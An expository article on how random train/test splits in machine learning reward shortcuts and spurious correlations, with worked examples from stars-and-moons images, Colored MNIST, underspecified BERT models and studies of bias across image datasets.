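# Why i.i.d. training and test splits reward spurious correlations and dataset biases in machine learning

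## What a random train/test split measures

In supervised machine learning, a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer. To measure how well it has learned, researchers usually shuffle a collection of examples, train the program on one part and test it on the rest. Most benchmarks in the field use this procedure, which is statistically sound but has a well-known weakness. If nearly all the photographs of cows in a collection show grass, both parts will show cows on grass, and a program that looks for grass will do well on the test without having learned much about cows.

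A training example consists of an input x, such as a photograph, and a label y, such as the word "cow". A classifier is a function f that takes an input and returns a label. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong the answer is. In the simplest case, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Neural networks usually train on a smooth substitute, because they need a loss that changes smoothly as their internal weights change. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches a family of possible classifiers for the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples. ERM minimises only this average, which contains no term for how the classifier arrives at its answers.

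*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice of testing on separate data to Bill Highleyman, who outlined many of its principles in his 1959 thesis on handwritten characters and mailed his dataset to other researchers. DARPA, the American defence research agency, made the practice the norm in the late 1980s, after years of grand promises had left its staff unsure whether the projects they funded were making progress. They asked for concrete problems, public training data and a score on data that the builders had not seen. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls the split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

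### What the held-out score guarantees

The test assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that one random process produced every training and test example. A single joint distribution P over inputs and labels describes this process, including how often each kind of input appears and which labels go with it. "Independent" means that one example gives no extra information about which others the process will produce. Ten frames of the same video clip are not independent, and if seven land in the training part and three in the test part, the score partly measures memorization. The test sample must also be independent of the training. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, states that test data used in any part of training, even to tune settings, can no longer give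 a valid estimate.

Researchers typically have just one dataset, so they divide it at random into training and test sets. P is then whatever process produced the dataset. That process may differ a good deal from the one that will supply inputs when people use the program, and shuffling the data can't remove the difference.

The quantity of interest is the risk, the expected loss on a new example from P:

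R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

The expected loss over the data distribution P can't be computed because P is unknown, so researchers estimate it with the average loss on n held-out examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which this estimate is valid: the evaluation data are independent of the model, they are i.i.d. samples from P, and there are enough of them.

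How many are enough follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a result of 1963 about averages of bounded independent quantities. With a loss of 0 or 1, each test example contributes a one for an error and a zero otherwise, so the test error is an average of n independent draws whose mean is R(f). The probability that the test error and the risk differ by t or more is then at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure rate δ and solving for t gives

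t = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ),

which is the margin in the hold-out bound of *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). For 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, ln 40 is about 3.69, dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, and the square root is 0.0136. A classifier that gets 93% of 10,000 test examples right therefore has, with 95% confidence, a true accuracy between about 91.6% and 94.4%. The usual normal approximation is a little kinder: Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, arrives at a margin of one point for the same 10,000 examples, and remarks that many popular benchmarks have test sets of this size. Precision is expensive, though. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

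This result is strong for so little work, since it holds for any classifier, regardless of its size or how it was trained. But it applies only to data from P. If the classifier is used on data from another distribution Q, the margin of 1.4 points no longer applies, and no wider margin replaces it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* states that when the distribution shifts between training and testing, one cannot say anything about generalisation without a further assumption about how the two distributions are related.

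Critics of benchmarks often worry about a different problem, the reuse of test sets. The bound covers a classifier that its builders fixed before they looked at the test data. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), testing k such classifiers increases the margin only to the order of √(log k / n), but using each score to decide what to build next can raise the bias to the order of √(k/n). For 100 models and 10,000 examples, these are roughly two points and ten points. The same paper cites replication studies in which popular benchmarks held up well despite years of such reuse, so the worst case seems to be rare. Models trained on web text raise a harder problem, because evaluators do not know what such a model has already seen and so cannot check the first of the three conditions. Hardt discusses this problem in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent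 Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Test set reuse and unknown training data can both break the guarantee, but spurious correlations cause trouble even when the guarantee holds and the test set is fresh.

### Memorising the training set

The split exists because a good score on the training data is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on new data. A program that stored every training example and looked up the labels would score 100% in training but have to guess on any new input. Milder versions of this are common and are called overfitting. The classifier fits peculiarities of the training sample that do not recur in other samples from P, so its error is low in training and higher in the test.

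Neural networks can memorize training labels even when the labels have no relation to the images. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels of image datasets with random ones, then trained standard networks with their usual settings. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the networks reached zero training loss. With a million random labels from 1,000 categories, one network still predicted the assigned label for 95.20% of its training examples.

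A network trained on random labels can do no better than guess on fresh CIFAR-10 examples, because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new pictures. Guessing among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the experiment's other result, that the same networks trained on the true labels reach low error on both training and test data, and do only slightly worse with all regularisers (devices meant to discourage overfitting) switched off. So a network that can memorise a million arbitrary labels need not do so when there is a pattern to find, and the test score, unlike the training score, shows which of the two happened.

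Dive into Deep Learning estimates that guaranteeing in advance that a deep network will generalise might take trillions of training examples, though in practice thousands are often enough for it to do so. Practitioners therefore check generalisation after training, on held-out data, which is a reasonable way to detect memorisation.

### Stars and moons

A model can pass this check and still have learned the wrong thing. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy dataset of 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. The stars were always somewhere in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons somewhere in the top left or bottom right. They trained a plain network of three fully connected layers, in which every pixel position has its own weights, on these images.

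The network reached 100% accuracy in training. It also told stars from moons easily in an i.i.d. test, which used new images with the same placement (the paper gives no percentage). When both shapes could appear anywhere on the canvas, its accuracy on 1,000 new images of each fell to 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

A rule of the form "top right or bottom left means star" should produce that figure. A star placed at random lands in one of those two quarters about half the time, so the rule is right about half the time. If the network had learned shape imperfectly, we would expect its accuracy to stay somewhat above chance, but it fell practically to chance.

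In this experiment, shape is the *core feature*, the property that the task's designers intend the model to use. Location is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in this dataset but not under the changes one cares about. Its statistical association with the label is a *spurious correlation*, which arises from how the researchers placed the shapes. A regularity that comes from how people collected, selected or labelled the data, and not from the task, is a *dataset bias*. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and in later testing or use. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) test uses examples that differ from the training distribution in a way that matters for the task. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on spurious features, passes the i.i.d. test and fails the OOD test.

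*Shortcuts*, a plain-language account in The Gradient by members of the same team, points out that location and shape were equally valid solutions to the problem the network was given, and that there was no reason to expect it to prefer shape. The location rule would work well if stars appeared only in those two quarters for as long as anyone used the classifier. It is a shortcut because people want a classifier that recognises stars and moons anywhere in the image. Colored MNIST is a similar toy dataset, in which the colour of a handwritten digit correlates with its label. The designers of such datasets know which feature is spurious because they put it there, but photographs and medical scans come without that information.

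Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole image and, in their design, averages the results over all positions. This architecture keeps the network from using the location rule, and it scored 100% both in training and when the shapes were moved. But the result does not quite prove that the network uses shape. The moons in the dataset are smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels also separates the two, and moving a shape does not change its pixel count. Only a test with varied sizes would show whether the network relies on pixel count.

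### Four nested sets of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues use this example to classify the decision rules a model might learn into nested sets. The largest set contains all possible rules, most of them useless. Training solutions are the rules that get the training data right. I.i.d. solutions are the training solutions that also get new samples from the same distribution right. The intended solution is the i.i.d. solution that keeps working when the distribution changes in ways that should not matter. The table places each of five rules for the stars and moons in the smallest set that contains it.

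| Smallest set | Rule | Training data | i.i.d. test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Training solutions | Look up the stored training image | passes | fails | fails |
| i.i.d. solutions | Read off the location | passes | passes | fails if location varies |
| i.i.d. solutions | Count the white pixels | passes | passes | fails if size varies |
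| Intended solution | Recognise the shape | passes | passes | passes |

Training removes rules that don't fit the training data, and the held-out test removes rules that only memorise it. An ordinary benchmark has no further test, and the location, pixel-counting and shape rules all score perfectly on it.

Overfitting and shortcuts are easy to confuse because both let a model do well on some data and badly on other data. An overfitted pattern is an accident of one sample, so a second sample from P will not contain it. Held-out data therefore reveal overfitting, and a larger training set usually reduces it. A shortcut relies on a pattern in P itself, so a second sample will contain it too. Ten times as many stars in the top right corner would only have made the location rule look better supported.

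### Two meanings of generalisation

The word "generalisation" has two meanings. In statistics, a classifier generalises if it does about as well on new samples from P as on its training data. In the everyday sense, a program has learned to tell a star from a moon only if it can do so anywhere on the page. The fully connected network generalised in the first sense but failed completely in the second.

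Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for odour, the ability disappeared. More trials in the same painted maze would have confirmed the first result every time. The story comes from a personal communication in the early 1990s, so it is an illustration more than evidence.

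Learning theory has mostly dealt with generalization in the statistical sense. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) credits the theory of the 1980s with explaining how an algorithm that has seen enough data from a distribution can predict further data from it. The theory does not settle whether the algorithm will predict well on a different test distribution. Even when the training distribution, test distribution, sample and family of candidate classifiers are all fixed, success still depends on which candidates the learning algorithm favours by default.

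A benchmark score supports a claim about a task only if the dataset represents the task properly and scores stay stable under relevant variations of it. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare this to psychological testing, where a score on a set of items supports a claim about intelligence only if the items fairly represent what people mean by intelligence. A random split provides no evidence that a benchmark meets either condition. The i.i.d. assumption also seldom holds once a model is in use, and Geirhos and colleagues cite a 2017 workshop panel where it was called "the big lie in machine learning".

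*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of research on predicting faults in machinery, found that papers claiming good generalisation seldom specify which of the two senses they mean. Most of the evidence came from held-out conditions within the range of the training data. Almost none of the studies set out to test generalisation to new machines or to operating conditions outside that range, which is the kind an engineer would care about.

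## Why the test cannot tell a shortcut from the intended rule

The stars-and-moons network showed that a rule based on location can match a rule based on shape on an i.i.d. test. In some datasets, the shortcut scores higher than the intended rule. Both outcomes follow from an argument about the most accurate possible classifier for a distribution P.

### The best predictor uses everything

Let the input have two parts, a core feature c and a spurious feature s. A classifier that sees only c does best by answering, for each value of c, with the label that most often goes with it. A classifier that sees both does best by answering with the label that most often goes with the pair. Because it is free to ignore s, its accuracy cannot be lower:

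E[ max_y P(y | c, s) ] ≥ E[ max_y P(y | c) ].

The two sides are equal when knowing s never changes the best answer. If an animal's shape always settles what it is, the background adds no information, and a classifier that uses only shape reaches the highest possible score. Other classifiers, including some that rely on the background, may tie with it. The left side is larger when s sometimes changes the best answer, for instance because the shape is hard to make out in some photographs. The most accurate classifier under P then has to use the background, and any classifier restricted to shape scores lower.

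A random split still exposes weak shortcuts. If grass appeared in 60% of the cow pictures and 40% of the others, a model that relied only on grass would score far below one that recognised cows. The inequality concerns the best use of s, which often means combining it with c.

Training favors using s a little more strongly than accuracy does. Classifiers usually train on the log loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to the right label, and the expected log loss is lowest when the model reports P(y | c, s) exactly. Any information about the label that s adds to c therefore lowers the loss, even where the most likely label stays the same. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) states as part of a theorem that ERM on a single environment takes up a spurious feature because doing so reduces the risk in that environment.

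Nothing in P marks s as spurious. According to a definition in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), a core feature has the same distribution given the label in training and in testing, while a spurious feature does not:

P_train(c | y) = P_test(c | y), but P_train(s | y) ≠ P_test(s | y).

This definition compares two distributions, but a random split supplies examples from only one. Suppose cow photographs from two countries follow the same distribution this year, but next year farmers in one country move their herds to the beach. Scores on this year's photographs cannot differ systematically between the two countries.

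Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, show formally that a classifier's risk in a new domain can remain undetermined even when researchers have unlimited data from the source domains and know which variables influence which. In one of their examples, ten binary causes determine the label, except that a hidden disturbance flips it 20% of the time. Another variable, W, predicts the disturbance almost perfectly in two source domains but carries no information about it in the target domain. A classifier that uses the ten causes and W is wrong on 1% and 4% of examples in the two source domains and on 49% in the target domain. A classifier that uses only the causes is wrong on 20% of examples in every domain, so it looks far worse on source data.

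Shuffling data before splitting it sometimes discards the information needed to tell a stable pattern from a spurious one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This discarded the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

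### When the shortcut scores higher: Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST so that the wrong feature, colour, predicts the training labels better than the digit's shape does. They gave each digit a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and flipped a quarter of these labels at random. Then they coloured each image red or green according to its final label, but used the opposite colour for 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in another and 90% in the test environment.

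The digit's shape therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reuses the dataset with 30,000 images in each training environment, so colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training data.

The errors in colour are independent of the errors in shape, so we can find the best rule for the pooled data by multiplying their probabilities for each of the four combinations.

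| | Pooled training data | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both right | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Only colour right | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Only shape right | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Both wrong | 3.75% | 22.5% |

Because there are only two labels, shape and colour predict the same label when both are right or both are wrong, so the choice between them matters only when they disagree. They disagree on 32.5% of the pooled images, and colour is right on about 65% of those (21.25 out of 32.5). The most accurate rule is therefore to follow colour at every disagreement, which means ignoring shape altogether. This rule scores 85% on the pooled data, against 75% for shape. In the test environment, colour scores 10% and shape still scores 75%.

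Even if each training environment were kept separate and split at random, colour would still score higher than the intended rule, because its accuracy is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, compared with 75% for the intended rule. Pooling the environments hides the fact that colour is more reliable in one than in the other.

Real networks performed much as the arithmetic predicts. Over ten runs, a small network trained by ERM averaged 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. The same kind of network trained on grey images averaged 73.5% and 73.0%. The 87.4% is above the 85% ceiling, presumably because the network memorised some of the flipped labels in its training images. The 17.1% is somewhat above the 10% that colour alone would give. Following shape instead of colour in about one in nine of the cases where they disagreed would be enough to produce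 that difference. Anyone choosing between the two networks by their scores in the training environments would pick the one that uses colour, because it scores about 14 points higher there. It scores about 56 points lower in the test environment, where the colours are reversed.

This example depends on the flipped labels. Without them, shape would predict every label correctly and colour could add nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore expect ERM to do well when it has data from enough environments and some classifier available to it makes no errors in any environment. They suggest that many ordinary tasks come close to this condition, because people chose the labels by looking at the same pictures that the model sees.

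The expectation is weaker when the label comes from something other than the input, as when a biopsy supplies the label for an X-ray. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photographs don't show, so the most accurate classifier for those photographs may have to use the ink. But a program meant to help with diagnosis would be given photographs taken before anyone had drawn on the lesion.

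### Using the background as a fallback

In Colored MNIST, the best rule ignores the core feature completely. Partial reliance on a shortcut is probably more common, and it is harder to notice because the model has also learned the core feature.

Suppose a dataset contains photographs of two kinds of animal. In 80% of them, the shape is readable and identifies the animal with certainty. In the rest, a model that uses only shape has to guess at random, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. Suppose also that the background fits the animal in 90% of the photographs, whether or not the shape is readable. A model that uses the shape when it is readable and the background otherwise scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 98%. If the association then reverses and the background fits in only 10% of photographs, this model's accuracy falls to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82%.

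| Rule | i.i.d. test | Background uninformative | Association reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, otherwise guess | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Background alone | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Shape, otherwise background | 98% | 90% | 82% |

On the i.i.d. test, a model that has learned nothing about animals scores the same as one that recognises every animal it can see. The model with the fallback scores 8 points higher than both, but after the reversal it scores 8 points lower than the model that guesses. When the background carries no information, the fallback is as accurate as guessing. The harm from a correlation therefore depends on how far it shifts, and the fallback does worse than guessing only when the background predicts the animal less accurately than a coin flip.

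The model is wrong on every photograph where the shape is unreadable and the background is misleading, and it makes no other errors. These photographs make up 2% of the i.i.d. test set, so they barely affect its average accuracy.

### When the scores tie: underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many different models with practically the same i.i.d. score. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations.

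One of their simplest illustrations is a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average time they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. A high β with a short D therefore fits the data as well as a lower β with a longer D, but the forecasts for the peak can differ by orders of magnitude. In the simulation, the forecast depended on the starting guess for D.

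Nobody can list all the neural networks that score equally well on a test, so the researchers produced some of them by changing the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the random choices made in training, such as a network's initial weights. They kept the data and the procedure the same, checked that the i.i.d. scores barely changed, and then tested the models on shifted data or probed them for a particular shortcut. The table gives some results for image classifiers and for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For BERT, the last column shows how closely a model's associations between gender and occupation correlate with American employment statistics. A higher correlation means that the model relies more on gender, which the tasks do not require.

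| System | Models | i.i.d. score | Shifted or probing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | 50 | 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | pixelated photographs: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| BiT, photographs | 30 | 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 points | altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT, sentence similarity | 100 | 0.87 to 0.90 (correlation with human ratings) | gender correlation: 0.3 to 0.7 |
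| BERT, finding what a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% | gender correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The BERT results are the most relevant to shortcuts because they measure reliance on one known spurious feature, the association between occupation and gender. Two models with nearly the same test score could differ by a factor of two in the strength of this association. It varied with both the random seed used in pretraining, when BERT learns from unlabelled text, and the seed used when fitting the model to the task.

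The medical results are more mixed. Ten models for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from their training data than on the standard test, and sampling noise does not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). The evidence is weaker for ten classifiers of skin conditions. Only one of the four skin types checked showed more variation than chance would readily produce (p = 0.03), and the researchers describe this finding as exploratory.

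In most of these experiments, picking the model with the best i.i.d. score would have been little better than picking at random for finding the best model on other data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 BERT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all of them scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test. Their ranking there had a correlation of only 0.07 with their ranking on HANS, a test in which shared words no longer signal that one sentence follows from the other. For 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure, chosen on British patients and tried on patients of other backgrounds, the correlation was 0.135. The correlation was higher on some tests, such as 0.40 and 0.43 for sentences with spelling errors, so i.i.d. scores were not always useless as a guide.

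These experiments do not show that a better seed would solve the problem. Pixelation cost the ResNet-50 models 56 points on average, far more than the differences between them, and some of that loss must come from detail that pixelation destroys. A large fall common to all the models suggests a shared cause that no choice of seed would remove. However, D'Amour and colleagues mostly varied only the seed, and they note that changing the optimiser or the learning rate as well would probably reveal a much wider range of tied models.

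Developers can rule out a shortcut without lowering the i.i.d. score only if a model without it can score just as well. In Colored MNIST, where using colour gave a higher score, ruling it out lowered accuracy in the training environments by 14 points, and most of that loss was unavoidable with any training method.

### Selection by the i.i.d. score

Developers use scores on the same distribution to guide their work from start to finish, not just to test the model after training. At each stage, these scores favour a shortcut that raises them.

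Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Take a simple model of the pooled Colored MNIST data that adds one weighted vote for colour and one for shape, each coded as +1 or −1. If both weights start at zero, the first update to each is proportional to how much more often the feature is right than wrong, which is 85 − 15 = 70 points for colour and 75 − 25 = 50 points for shape. At the end of training, the ratio of the weights equals the ratio of the log odds, ln(85/15) ≈ 1.73 to ln(75/25) ≈ 1.10, so the model follows colour whenever the two features disagree. This calculation assumes only that colour predicts the label better, not that it is easier to learn.

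Developers train many versions of a model with different settings, or save one version at many points during training, and keep whichever scores highest on a held-out part of the training data. Early stopping ends training when this score no longer improves. With 10,000 held-out images from Colored MNIST, the standard error of a score near 85% is about 0.36 points. A rule that follows colour scores ten points higher than one that follows shape, so developers will choose it practically every time, and a larger held-out set makes this wrong choice even more certain.

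*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) shows how strong this selection can be. The paper compares training methods, many of them designed to cope with shifts, on Colored MNIST and picks each method's settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. When the colours reversed, all nine methods in one comparison scored between 10.0% and 10.5%, the accuracy that colour alone would give. One of the nine, invariant risk minimisation, had reached 66.9% in an experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, who proposed the method. The two experiments may also differ in ways other than selection.

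In the same results, when the reversed environment was one of the two used for training, colour agreed with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled images. Plain ERM then scored about 73% on the environment left out, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone. With the training method unchanged, the model relied on whichever feature predicted the label better in the pooled data.

Choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy can also mean rejecting better models that a search has already found. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) compared this rule with a different criterion across twelve training methods, with twenty random settings for each. On Colored MNIST, the alternative consistently picked models that did better in the unseen environment. On PACS, it helped only slightly, and for seven of the twelve methods. Other researchers avoided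 the problem by choosing models on data from the test environment. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) notes that earlier work on most domain generalization methods had chosen models only this way. This can work, but a developer with a single dataset doesn't have the shifted data it requires.

The last stage is choosing which methods to develop further. Geirhos and colleagues observe that rules which solve both the training set and the i.i.d. test set usually rank high on leaderboards, the public tables that list models by benchmark score. A method that stopped a network from reading colour would score around 73% on a Colored MNIST leaderboard, below standard training, and a researcher who saw only the leaderboard would have little reason to pursue it. This effect is harder to measure than the effect on a single model, so the case for it is based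 more on this reasoning than on experiments.

When models score about the same, their order on a leaderboard can also reflect noise. D'Amour and colleagues tested five BERT models that differed only in their pretraining seed on StereoSet, a benchmark for social stereotypes. The five models' overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data. StereoSet itself tests for unwanted associations, so moving to a better kind of test does not remove this problem. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing several seeds before drawing conclusions about a design.

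### "Spurious" depends on the shift

A defender of the random split could reply that nothing has gone wrong if the photographs the model is used on really do come from P. The model with the fallback then gets 98% of them right, and removing the background would only make it less accurate.

The reply is correct but incomplete, and much of the literature accepts its main premise, that no feature is spurious in itself. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) discusses a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear over water more often, both in the world and in the dataset. The background is spurious if the aim is to classify the bird by its own features, but if the aim is to classify by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's features are spurious. *Does Invariant Risk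 Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions of Colored MNIST in which colour keeps its relation to the label across environments and the digit does not, so a network that relies on the digit is taking the shortcut.

Definitions of "spurious" that leave out the shift have problems. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, calls an attribute spurious if it doesn't predict the label, but under P colour predicts the label better than shape does. Steinmann and colleagues object that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. In statistics, "spurious" usually means non-causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and night-time brightness, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon.

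A feature can predict the label reliably without causing it, so causation is not quite the right criterion either. In the example from Jalaldoust and colleagues, a third classifier uses only a variable that is downstream of the label, not a cause of it. This classifier is wrong on 3% and 5% of the source examples and 4% of the target examples, because the process that produces the variable stays the same across domains. Using only causal features would raise the error to 20%. This example contradicts the assumption in Fokoué's proof that any feature with a stable relation to the label must be causal. The working definition from Arjovsky and colleagues seems safer. They call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

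The defence of the random split therefore depends on a forecast about future use. A score from the split is no evidence for that forecast, and sometimes the planned use already contradicts it, as with the ink around the skin lesions. To calculate how confident the forecast has to be, let q be the share of future cases in which the correlation is reversed. On Colored MNIST, following colour scores 85 − 75q on average and following shape scores 75, so colour is the better choice only if q is below about 13%. In the photograph example, the fallback scores 98 − 16q and guessing scores 90, so the fallback is better if q is below 50%. A developer with good reason to expect stable backgrounds should probably use them.

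The defence also justifies only some uses of benchmark scores. A score of 98% on animal photographs may support the claim that a program will label similar photographs correctly, but not that it recognises the animals in 98% of photographs, because it recognises them in 80% and relies on the scenery for the rest. This would be true even if the distribution of photographs never changed.

When a model that uses a shortcut scores no higher than one that doesn't, the defence of the shortcut is very weak, because there is no gain to offset the risk. D'Amour and colleagues examined models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records and found that they relied, to varying degrees, on the time of day and on which laboratory tests doctors had ordered. Whether this matters depends on how stable hospital routines are where the model is used. In a preliminary experiment, they retrained a model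 without the time of day, and its i.i.d. performance did not change.

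## How biases enter datasets and survive a random split

Whether a correlation will last depends partly on what produced it. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, from those that the sampling of a dataset creates. For example, if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the signature predicts the label because of how the pictures were collected.

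A random split preserves biases from both collection and labelling because it happens after those steps. If a feature agrees with the label in 90% of a large dataset, it will also agree in about 90% of a random test set of 10,000 examples, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

### Routes into a dataset

Some regularities enter a dataset without anyone making a mistake. Boats are nearly always on water, and Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, point out that a classifier may learn to recognize the water instead of the boat unless the dataset also has many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats. The way people photograph things adds less visible patterns. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, grouped about 40 million captioned web images by topic and compared their camera data. Football pictures tended to have longer focal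 lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. A random split puts long-lens football pictures in both the training and test sets, since the people who took the test pictures had the same reasons to use a long lens.

Where builders look for examples can also bias a dataset. When Torralba and Efros searched Google for pictures of mugs, almost all the handles faced right. Leaving things out can introduce bias too, because a car detector learns what is not a car from the other pictures in its dataset. Torralba and Efros trained detectors on six datasets and tested them with negative ("not car") examples pooled from all six. For the detector trained on SUN09, a collection of scenes, average precision (a score out of 100 for ranking true cases above false ones) fell from 67.6 to 53.8. Two other detectors lost 16% to 18% of their scores, while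 the one trained on ImageNet, whose negative examples are more varied, lost nothing. A random split would have hidden the weakness, because it draws the test's negative examples from the same narrow pool.

Annotators have their own habits, such as using "grass" or "lawn" for the same thing, and these habits cause more bias when annotators write the examples as well as label them. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, crowd workers wrote sentences that follow from a given sentence, contradict it or do neither. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, this means about 59% of the pairs with it are. Researchers found in 2018 that a model can often guess the label from the worker's sentence alone.

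Ravuru and Srivastava search for such cues automatically and keep a cue only if it predicts the label in both one part of the data and a held-out part, which is a sensible way to rule out flukes. Success on held-out data, which would raise a model's benchmark score, is therefore used here as evidence that the dataset is biased. Because a model may not use every cue in the data, they also edited cues out of sentences and checked whether the predictions changed. This confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate cues and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on six.

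Programs that generate questions can be even more regular than people. Suppose a program fills in the template "Is there a ___ in the picture?" with something that is in the picture 70% of the time and something absent the other 30%. A model that always answers "yes" scores 70% without using the picture. The same program generates the training and test questions with the same settings, so both sets have the same excess of "yes" answers. Holding out whole templates for the test would change the wording but not necessarily this excess.

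The place or instrument that produced an example can also predict its label. If one hospital supplies most of the scans of sick patients, any mark its scanner leaves predicts disease, and shuffling puts that hospital's scans in both the training and test sets. JPEG compression and the camera model leave similar marks in image files, and *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) showed that they affect which pictures an image-recognition network represents as similar.

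Stojnić and colleagues then tested the effect of correlating such marks with the label. They recompressed the training images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes, using 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned each class one combination, applied it to a chosen share of the class's images, and used random combinations for the rest. As this share grew large, the trained networks became less accurate on the original test images but more accurate on test images compressed by the same scheme as the training images. A random split of the altered dataset would have shown only the increase in accuracy.

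Weak correlations caused no noticeable loss in this experiment, and the natural correlation between JPEG settings and class in ImageNet is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Compression alone is therefore unlikely to account for much of an ordinary ImageNet score.

### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros studied dataset bias by testing whether a classifier could tell which dataset an image came from. They trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets and tested it on 300 new images from each. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

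Some of this is unsurprising, because some datasets were meant to collect city streets and others countryside or single objects. To control for this, Torralba and Efros repeated the game with cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier still scored 61%, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet included many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

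They also measured how much these differences hurt performance by training classifiers to find pictures containing cars, then testing each on its own dataset and on the other five. The table gives average precision.

| Training dataset | Own test images | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
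| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean | 53.4 | 27.5 |

The classifier trained on Caltech-101 scores nearly perfectly on that dataset's own test set but loses almost three quarters of its score on other datasets. The one trained on PASCAL VOC keeps most of its score on other datasets, though its score on its own test set is unimpressive. An i.i.d. test on each dataset would not have shown how much these scores drop on other data.

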